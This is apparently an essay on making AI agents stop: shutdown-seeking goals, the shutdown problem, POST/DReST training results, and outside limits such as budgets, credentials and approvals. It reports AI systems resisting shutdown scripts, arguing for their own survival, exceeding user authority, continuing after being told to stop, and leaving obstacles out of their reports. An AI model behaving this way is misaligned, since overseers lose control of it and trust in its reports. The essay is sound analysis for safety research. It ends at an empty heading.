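Suppose that an agent is certain to fail without resources, and that each unit of resources it acquires halves its chance of failure. With n units, its chance of success is

1 − (1/2)^n

The first unit raises the chance of success from zero to 50%, the second raises it to 75%, and the tenth brings it to about 99.9%. The gain from each extra unit soon becomes tiny, but it never reaches zero. An agent that maximizes that chance therefore always has a reason to acquire another unit, even though its task is finite.

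Suppose that each unit carries a penalty of 0.01 on the same scale, so a unit is worth acquiring only if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. The sixth unit adds about 1.6 points and the seventh would add only about 0.8, so the agent stops at six, with a 98.4% chance of success.

The agent stops because resources have a cost. If they became a hundred times cheaper, it would continue to 13 units. The total stays this small only if extra resources quickly stop helping. If n units instead left a failure chance of 1/(n + 1), the agent would stop at nine units at the original cost and at 99 units at the lower one. A cost restrains the agent only if it counts in the agent's own goal. If the agent takes electricity from a hospital, for example, the hospital's loss will restrain it only if its designers succeeded in including that loss in the goal.

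An agent may keep working after it has almost certainly reached its goal, a problem that Goldstein and Robinson call "entrenchment" in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). It arises when an agent maximizes expected utility, is never completely certain of anything, and values only reaching its goal. They imagine an agent that has to make at least a thousand paperclips. It has made a million and is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, but it can still raise its confidence by making more or gathering more evidence. If its goal were to make exactly a thousand, it would have no reason to make spares, though it could keep recounting. A deadline may work better, since nothing the agent does afterwards can change whether it finished on time. Even then, an agent that is unsure of the date might continue.

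Freedom to Marry's staff and donors had other campaigns to support, but an AI system with a single goal has no better use for its resources unless its designers give it one.

Another possible remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In the first example, a satisficer that requires a 95% chance of success could stop at five units, which give it a chance of about 96.9%. It would then have no reason to recount its paperclips, so satisficing does address entrenchment.

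A satisficer may still choose an extreme plan. Acquiring a million units also gives the agent at least a 95% chance of success, and seizing a power station might too. The threshold only rules out plans that are too likely to fail. The agent may choose the first acceptable plan it finds, and some extreme plans are easy to find. For instance, it could build a second agent that maximizes the chance of success and have that agent do the work. Designers could require the acceptable plan with the smallest downsides, but they would again have to make sure that the agent counted every important downside.

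Wolfson stated Freedom to Marry's goal in words that his staff and donors understood, but the people who train an AI system can only reward its behaviour and hope it learns the goal they intended. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, a system is supposed to learn to make a thousand paperclips but learns to make as many as possible. Both goals produce the same behaviour up to the thousandth paperclip, so training that ends there could not reveal the difference.

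### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose a system whose only final goal is shutdown. The system would be useless if it switched itself off immediately, so people would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done some work. In one example, people lock the off button in a safe that opens only if someone cracks a code, and offer the system access in exchange for completing tasks. While the system can't hack, completing the tasks is its best way to reach the button. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

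Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described a similar agent in 2016. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), their agent knows its environment and receives a negative reward at every step until it shuts down, after which the reward is zero. It therefore shuts down immediately if it can. If the reward is −1 per step, running for ten steps brings −10, while stopping now brings 0. Adding 2 to the reward for each running step would make the agent keep running, since ten steps would then bring +10.

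Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to specify as an AI system's goal than something like human flourishing, and that the same goal would suit systems doing very different jobs. Designers could define shutdown as a fall in the system's computing use below some threshold, and in training they could give the system a large reward whenever it pressed an off button. But the system might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. It might also learn to maximize the number of times it shuts down, which would give it a reason to make sure that someone always turned it back on.

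The second benefit of giving a system the goal of shutting down is that it is less likely to entrench itself. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking them, but once an agent has shut down, it can't do anything more. An agent with this goal also can't mistakenly believe it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it has not shut down.

A system that wants to shut down might still try to disempower people first, for fear that they would prevent it from trying again if its first attempt failed. Goldstein and Robinson think it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutting down, since people might block a system that tried to overpower them. They also consider a system that regards all its copies as itself and concludes that it must destroy them all to shut down completely. The system therefore has to value shutdown and share its designers' idea of what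 shutdown means.

The third benefit is that the goal works as a tripwire. If a system can reach its off button only by using a dangerous ability, such as hacking or escaping from a locked room, it will switch itself off soon after acquiring that ability. This removes the immediate danger and shows its operators what the system had learned to do, without constant monitoring. But the tripwire works only if training has succeeded. A system that secretly had another goal could behave like a safe one until its operators released it, and would have no reason to press the button.

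### Threats and leftover agents

A system that is trying to be shut down may manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson attribute this objection to a 2015 paper on the shutdown problem by Nate Soares and colleagues, who instead proposed agents indifferent to shutdown. The system isn't safe if the manipulation is harmful, and it isn't useful if people give in and keep switching it off.

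Goldstein and Robinson reply that this only shows that designers must choose the obstacles carefully. They add that giving a system the goal of shutdown lets designers fail safely and try again. Suppose a system is meant to produce cute pictures of animals but produces disturbing ones so that people will switch it off. Its operators can switch it off and change the next version so that misbehaving brings less reward than working. They might also use a slow shutdown, cutting the system's computing power until it is still on but can do almost nothing, which would make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than doing the work.

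This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for a system whose quickest way to alarm people is to cause serious damage, because the first failure could be disastrous. Promptly switching off a system after it threatens someone also gives it the shutdown it was trying to bring about. A slow shutdown would avoid that, but operators would have to keep a dangerous system running, even if at reduced power, when they most wanted to turn it off.

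Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, then using that process to build systems with ordinary goals. This would avoid the problem of deployed systems manipulating their users, but those systems would have no tripwire.

Another objection is that the system might leave other agents running. If its operators promise to switch it off once it has made enough paperclips, it may build new agents to speed up the work, and these need not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the system, like people building AI, would risk creating agents that learn the wrong goal. It would therefore have a reason to make them safe, probably by giving them the goal of shutdown too.

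That answer covers only the period before the system shuts down. During that period, the system has a reason to prevent a dangerous new agent it has created from interfering with its shutdown. Once the system has shut down, nothing the agent does can affect whether the system reached its goal, so the system has no reason to care whether it leaves the agent running. Similarly, a campaign's closure doesn't guarantee that its successor will also close.

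The nearest organizational parallel to a shutdown-seeking AI system is a liquidating trust, which exists only to finish its business and end. Courts and creditors may have to hurry a trustee along, but operators have to delay a shutdown-seeking system because its goal gives it a reason to hurry. The trustee also has a document that defines when the work is finished, while the system has only whatever concept of shutdown it learned in training.

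### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that neither hurries towards shutdown nor resists it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Thornley's version of the problem as the challenge of designing an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise pursues goals competently.

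In 2024 Thornley published theorems that show why it is difficult to design an agent that lets people shut it down. In his model, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. He assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

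The agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed, and another theorem implies that this will be rare. Suppose an agent considers a certain short trajectory exactly as good as a certain long one. Under the theorem's conditions, even a slight improvement to the long trajectory will give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and even a slight improvement to the short one will give it a reason to seek shutdown. Designers would have to keep the two trajectories exactly equal in value to the agent as circumstances changed.

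Thornley also showed that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent will earn one unit of reward in every future step if it avoids shutdown and nothing if it doesn't, and that it values each step's reward at a fraction γ of the previous step's. The future is then worth

γ/(1 − γ)

to it today. If γ is 0.9, it will pay up to nine units to avoid shutdown, and if γ is 0.99, it will pay up to 99. Designers want patient agents because long projects need them, but an agent that cares about distant rewards will also pay more to remain able to collect them.

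Thorstad objects that these results don't show that an agent would ignore a request to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when told to. A request similarly changes an AI agent's situation, because it is evidence that continuing might be harmful and gives an agent that respects people's wishes a further reason to comply. Thornley's first theorem compares running with shutting down but leaves out such requests.

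This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe. But the agent will respond well to a request only if it cares about harm or people's wishes, and Thornley is asking what to do if training fails to make it care. He regards his proposal as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to dislike resisting shutdown.

Experiments offer some evidence that language models resist shutdown. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got past the script and went on to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok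 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by explaining the reason for it. Unclear instructions therefore seem to have caused much of the resistance. The original result still fits instrumental convergence quite well, because shutdown would have stopped the models from finishing their task.

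### No preference between short and long lives

Both Thornley's theorems and an earlier one by Soares and colleagues assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that if it has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either will create one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

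1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A preference in this sense is only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

People have incomplete preferences too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent this, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint. If the mint were made bad enough, though, this person would prefer pistachio. A POST agent would not form a preference between two trajectories of different lengths however much either one changed in quality, so its designers no longer have to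 keep the two perfectly balanced.

Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it could instead avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. For his purposes, training only needs to be able to produce this behavior, whether or not it counts as rational.

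Thornley argues that POST would not make a capable agent choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, which would be dangerous. On this argument, such an agent in the real world never chooses between a definitely short trajectory and a definitely long one. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, and its actions change only the probabilities.

In his main example, an agent that people have failed to align cares only about paperclips and will run for either one step or two. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to run for two steps.

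| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short trajectory | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 0 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Long trajectory | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 paperclips | 1.8 paperclips |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares trajectories only with others of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none if the trajectory is short, and three instead of two if it is long. The only advantage of resisting is that it makes the long trajectory more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer long trajectories to short ones, so it always allows shutdown.

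This conclusion requires more than POST, so Thornley adds the principle that a competent agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose an ice cream shop picks a customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, and the customer has no preference between the flavours on it. The customer would be foolish to bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. With this principle and some technical conditions, POST implies neutrality, Thornley's term for never giving anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. A neutral agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown or to hasten it.

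Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. Thornley discusses several exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also create new agents that are not neutral. Thornley thinks it would be more likely to copy itself, since copying is easy and would preserve its neutrality. Making a capable non-neutral agent would probably require a separate training process, which people could watch for.

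A subtler exception arises if an agent that resists and survives would take its survival as evidence that it is powerful, and would then expect to make ten paperclips. Resisting is still worse if the trajectory is short, but it is now better if the trajectory is long, so neutrality no longer determines the choice. Thornley's best reply is that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist and would almost certainly fail. That seems right for his example, but it depends on weak resistance being ineffective.

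### Whether a neutral agent would be useful

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs might seem unlikely to plan ahead. Thornley considers an agent that can either add $1 to a user's bank account now or make an investment that pays $3 in the next step, if the agent is still running. The first option is better if the agent stops before the next step, and the second is better if it keeps running, so neutrality doesn't determine which one it should choose.

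He therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If X and Y could lead to the same trajectory lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l, and the sums cover every possible length. This is ordinary expected utility without the probabilities of the different lengths. If each dollar counts equally, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, while investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

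Neutrality+, the stronger condition, makes the agent more useful but makes the exception about evidence more serious. If each paperclip counts equally, resisting shutdown in that case scores 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing it scores 4. An agent that follows Neutrality+ must therefore resist, whereas Neutrality alone permits either choice.

Because the agent ignores the probability of each length, it would make the same investment whether early shutdown was 1% or 99% likely. Trainers could give less weight to utility at unlikely lengths, but the weights must not change when the agent makes a length more or less likely. Otherwise the agent would have a reason to influence its own shutdown. Thornley compares this agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

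Such a person would plan for the future but wouldn't look before crossing the road. A delivery robot with these preferences might refuse a slightly longer route around a hazard, unless its trainers had made damage to the robot count as a separate loss. It might be as indifferent to an accidental breakdown as to a deliberate shutdown by its operators.

### Training for neutrality

Standard training tends to produce agents that always choose the same action in the same situation, and such agents can't satisfy POST. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length.

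The agent goes through the same small environment many times, in what the researchers call mini-episodes. A series of these makes up a meta-episode. In mini-episode number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N_i(L = l) − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and N_i(L = l) is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose its current trajectory length, l. There are k available lengths, so the agent would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times if it had divided its choices equally. Dividing by m, the largest total value of coins the agent could collect at that length, prevents longer trajectories from being more rewarding just because they offer more coins.

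Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long trajectory in the first two mini-episodes. In the third, the exponent for another long trajectory is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent receives 90% of the basic reward. For a short trajectory, the exponent is 0 − 1 = −1, so it receives about 111%. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between the two lengths. The researchers prevent this by hiding those choices, so the agent does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as possible. They proved that any policy that maximizes this reward over a series of more than one mini-episode is as neutral and useful as possible by their own measures.

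Their measure of neutrality is

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

The researchers first tested simple agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes of squares containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button by moving onto it. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. Ordinary agents learned to press the button almost every time and collect the coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time and collected the most valuable coin available either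 way. They took about as long as ordinary agents to learn to collect coins.

Nobody will know the exact value of m for complex tasks, so Thornley and colleagues left it out of one experiment and varied the value of one length's coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This result is reassuring about small errors in m, but a score of 0.5 is not very demanding, since an agent that chose one length 89% of the time would reach it.

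### Results with neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trained with DReST stay neutral in environments they haven't seen before. They used two standard training methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 others. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice, in which it had to pick one of five plans, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. They then tested it on 1,000 descriptions with higher coin values than any in training.

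| System | Usefulness in testing | Neutrality in testing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1 | 0.966 |

In the gridworlds, the DReST agents were less useful than the ordinary ones in training but more useful in testing. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from fitting the training mazes too closely. If so, their advantage in testing is a side effect that other forms of randomness might also produce, and it may not carry over to larger systems. The language model trained with DReST took considerably longer than the ordinary one to reach maximum usefulness.

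Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models a chance to resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. This option had a higher expected reward, but the alternative gave a higher reward for any given trajectory length and preserved oversight. Across 100 test prompts, the ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST models 47% of the time.

This is a large reduction, but Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would never influence the overseer in this situation, because doing so is worse at every length. The 47% rate looks more like a habit of choosing at random. Training had rewarded the model for splitting its choices between two good options, and the model may have treated the new choice the same way.

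*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the research, reports more encouraging results for larger models. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models in situations where they could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred. DReST training roughly halved the average probability that they would do so. Qwen's was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's was 0.42 before and 0.23 afterwards. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama. The trained models clearly leaned towards leaving shutdown alone, which random choice would not explain. But they would still have interfered in roughly a quarter of cases, which is far too often for a safety measure.

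Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values, because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length. Cullen and colleagues call this a hypothesis they have yet to test. They also plan to test whether agents trained on choices between definite lengths become neutral when outcomes are uncertain. The argument depends on their doing so, because agents in use will always face uncertain outcomes.

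### The price of not caring

Thorstad mainly objects that POST makes agents perform worse. Suppose that a gridworld run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra coin were worth a million times as much. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

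He likens this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you would be better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay to protect a car because the payment is a waste whether or not the windscreen gets smashed. Thornley replies that the car's owner prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one.

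Thornley's reply shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but Thorstad is rightly concerned with what its users lose. They lose something whenever a longer run would have been worth having and the agent could have secured it. The loss is smaller if people decide how long the agent runs, because they can extend a valuable run themselves. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and Thorstad doubts that they are likely to.

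Severance pay, which made closure less costly for employees at Atlantic and Freedom to Marry, is the closest organizational equivalent to POST. But severance only makes closing more attractive relative to continuing, so a good enough offer to stay could still outweigh it, whereas POST would remove the comparison. Severance is more like an older proposal for AI, which adjusts an agent's utility so that shutdown is always exactly as good as continuing.

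Atlantic temporarily cut its grants in 2002 to avoid closing too early. A neutral foundation would not have given up any grants just to reach its planned closing date.

Atlantic's trustees could explain to one another why they wanted the foundation to end, and outsiders can use their minutes and interviews to compare those reasons with what they did. Researchers mostly have to infer a trained agent's preferences from its choices. An agent that picks the short trajectory half the time may be neutral about shutdown, or it may only have learned to choose at random when a question looks like the ones in its training.

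## Expiry dates and resource limits imposed on AI systems

People can also limit an AI agent from outside, without knowing what it prefers. They can give it a fixed amount of money or computing power, confine it to one task, or set a date when its access expires. Unlike POST, these limits should hold even if training fails.

| Limit | What stops the agent | Organizational counterpart | Who must act to extend it |
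|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Its money, time or computing power runs out | Atlantic's endowment | Whoever pays for the agent |
| Permission for one task | Other systems refuse its requests | A limited-purpose entity | The administrator of those systems |
| Expiring credential | Its digital key stops working | A sunset clause | Whoever issues the keys |
| Deployment with an end date | The operator's software switches it off | The Resolution Trust Corporation | The operator |

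### How the limits work

A budget needs a meter that the agent can't alter. Before each step, software outside the agent compares what the agent has used with its allowance, and blocks the step if nothing is left. An agent with $100 that spends 50 cents a step can take 200 steps. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same $100 buys 2,000 steps, so a spending limit loosens as prices fall. Falling prices don't loosen a limit on steps or hours, although a more capable agent gets more done in each step or hour.

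A budget will end an agent only if it is granted once and never refilled. If the allowance refills every month, the agent can continue indefinitely, like a permanent foundation. An agent that is allowed to spend the money it earns could also outlast its budget, just as Atlantic's endowment stopped shrinking when its returns kept pace with its grants.

A budget limits how long an agent works but not what it does in that time. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 everyday tasks, with a five-minute deadline for each. In one run, a user asked for a figure stored in the agent's workspace. The agent searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

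To confine an agent to one task, an administrator lists what it may do, such as reading one mailbox. The mail server then checks each request against the list and refuses anything else, such as deleting a message. The list has to be narrow to be useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at Anthropic asked Claude, the model behind the company's coding agent, to set up access for viewing billing records. Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

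The restrictions also have to cover any helpers the agent uses. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counted 42 cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authority while delegating, for instance by giving another agent excessive permissions.

A credential is a digital key that a program sends with each request. The issuer writes an expiry time into the key, and the service receiving the request checks it against its own clock. After that time, the service refuses requests made with the key, and the program loses access until someone issues a new one. As under the Texas sunset law, access ends if nobody acts. But many systems renew their keys automatically. In those systems, the expiry date still limits the damage from a stolen key, but nobody has to decide whether the agent should continue.

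Sudden expiry can also do harm. An AI agent that loses access halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a mess. A Texas agency has a year to wind down, and designers can similarly give an AI agent a short period to finish work it has already begun, without starting anything new.

An end date for a whole deployment works similarly, except that the operator's own software stops the agent. Developers usually keep a commercial model running until they decide to retire it. Default endings are easier to find in single work sessions that stop until a person continues them.

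### Instructions and enforced limits

Telling an agent what it may do is a much weaker limit than making everything else impossible. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that were restrained only by their users' instructions, with the forbidden actions still technically possible. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent exceeded the authority its user had given it. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its settings and the software that ran it. In one case, an agent allowed to consult a programming forum posted a reply from the user's account and revealed sensitive code.

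The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers based their tasks on 44 real cases of overstepping and added pressures that might lead an agent to do the same. Greater skill didn't seem to reduce overstepping, since combinations of model and software that finished more tasks overstepped no more or less often than the others. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate. Agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than when malicious text instructed them to (17.6%).

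An agent may even lose its instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent apparently lost the rule about waiting when it condensed her large inbox to fit its working memory, and it started deleting emails. It continued after she told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer it was using. If the agent had only had permission to read her email, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the rule.

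People rely on instructions partly because enforced limits take more work. Sandboxing, for example, isolates an agent's tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A common compromise is for the agent to ask a person's permission as it goes.

### What renewal becomes in practice

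Each request for permission works like a small renewal, since the agent can't take an action unless the person approves it. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention.

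A more direct test involved 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative. Still, the decline looks like fatigue.

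People examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although many who do so presumably just want a better plan. This suggests that an expiry date should lead to a few substantial reviews instead of many small ones. The reviews would have to come much more often than the 12-yearly ones in Texas, because an AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

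Asking the user first might still help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference may arise because agents that ask are also more cautious in other ways. The user in these tests was also simulated and instructed to refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed, and it could not tire of requests as a person might.

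Owners don't refuse renewals at random. If an agent has been useful for 50 weeks, its owner will probably renew it in the 51st, and may by then have stopped checking it closely. If refusals were random, even a low refusal rate would end most agents eventually. With a 3% chance of refusal at each weekly renewal, only about a fifth of agents would last a year.

A company that has reorganized its work around an AI agent would lose out immediately if it let the agent expire, while the risks of renewing it are uncertain and may fall on other people. A renewal review is therefore more likely to change the agent's permissions than to end it, much as Texas continues most of the state agencies it reviews. Such reviews are still useful, but an expiry date that owners routinely extend only schedules reviews and shouldn't count as an end condition.

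Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people allow more autonomy as they gain experience.

In August 2026 Anthropic handed most of these approvals to another AI system, called auto mode, which became the default on several Claude Code plans. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person again. Auto mode probably makes individual actions safer, but it also removes many of the moments when the agent would have needed a person's permission to continue.

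### What remains after a system stops

Stopping an AI agent ends one running instance of a program. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, remain in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can start the same model again. Copies may be running on other machines, and a new instance can read the old one's stored notes and continue its work. The developer may also be training a successor.

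A stopped process that leaves all this behind has hardly ended by the successor test. Atlantic would have needed another fortune to reopen, but storing a model's weights costs very little.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in line with their number, but it wants to be able to bring old ones back. It also promises to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them.

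Safety is one of Anthropic's reasons for making the retirement of models less final. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other options. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if it is less final. Severance pay had a similar purpose at Atlantic. Anthropic also mentions users who are attached to particular models, research on old models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

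Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paid subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access. The company also gave the model a newsletter for its essays. This arrangement is closer to the "shadow perpetuity" that Atlantic's trustees debated than to a closure, though Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

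A model whose weights are preserved can be restarted, so a shutdown lasts only as long as people stand by their decision. This may make people more willing to stop a system, since an operator who can restart a model next week risks much less than a politician who closes an agency. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, a later manager or a thief could restart it too. Ending it permanently would require deleting every copy, and it's hard to prove that no copy remains.

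### How well agents kept to their limits in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models generally gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal chat service.

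OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it until the user decides to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that there had been no serious breaches in the several weeks since.

People were also slow to react to other breaches. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot even though OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a June incident that OpenAI discovered only in late September. A model had spent test currency with no real value from someone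 else's account, without the account holder's permission, after judging that this would do no harm.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and its reports of what it had done were less reliable than its predecessor's.

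Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. The two changes may be connected, since an agent that learns to overcome obstacles may treat a limit as another obstacle. Jain said the right balance was hard to find. OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to keep refining the underlying model.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release, is contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release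 after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and nothing outside the simulation was at risk.

Both results could be right, because the situations differed. Neither shows how often GPT-6 Astra would exceed its authority in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at recognizing artificial tests, which makes the test results harder to interpret. Tests can make a model look worse than it is as well as better, since OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

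OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. It had paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

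### Whether outside limits will keep working

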